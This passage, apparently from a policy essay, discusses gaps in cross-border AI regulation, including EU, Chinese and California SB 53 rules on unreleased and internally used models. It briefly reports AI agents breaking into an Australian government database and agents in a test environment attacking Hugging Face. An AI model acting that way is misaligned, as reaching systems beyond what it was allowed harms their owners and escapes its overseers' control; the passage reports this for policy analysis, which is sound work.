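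When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, Australia could apply its own law afterwards, but it had no authority to inspect the model in California or order the company to shut it down. The European Commission can remove a model from the European market, but that would not stop an agent running on American servers from attacking European ones. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur. She says the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN (Uuk). Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the groups behind the open letter want the EU to support it.

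European law largely exempts AI models that have not been released, and Chinese law exempts those the public cannot use. These exemptions made sense when an unreleased model could do little harm. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment, and developers now use their best models internally to build the next ones.

A developer's home government can regulate how the developer uses its own models internally, and California has started to. Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from that use. The companies write these assessments themselves, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A foreign government has no right to see the summaries, even if its systems might be the target.
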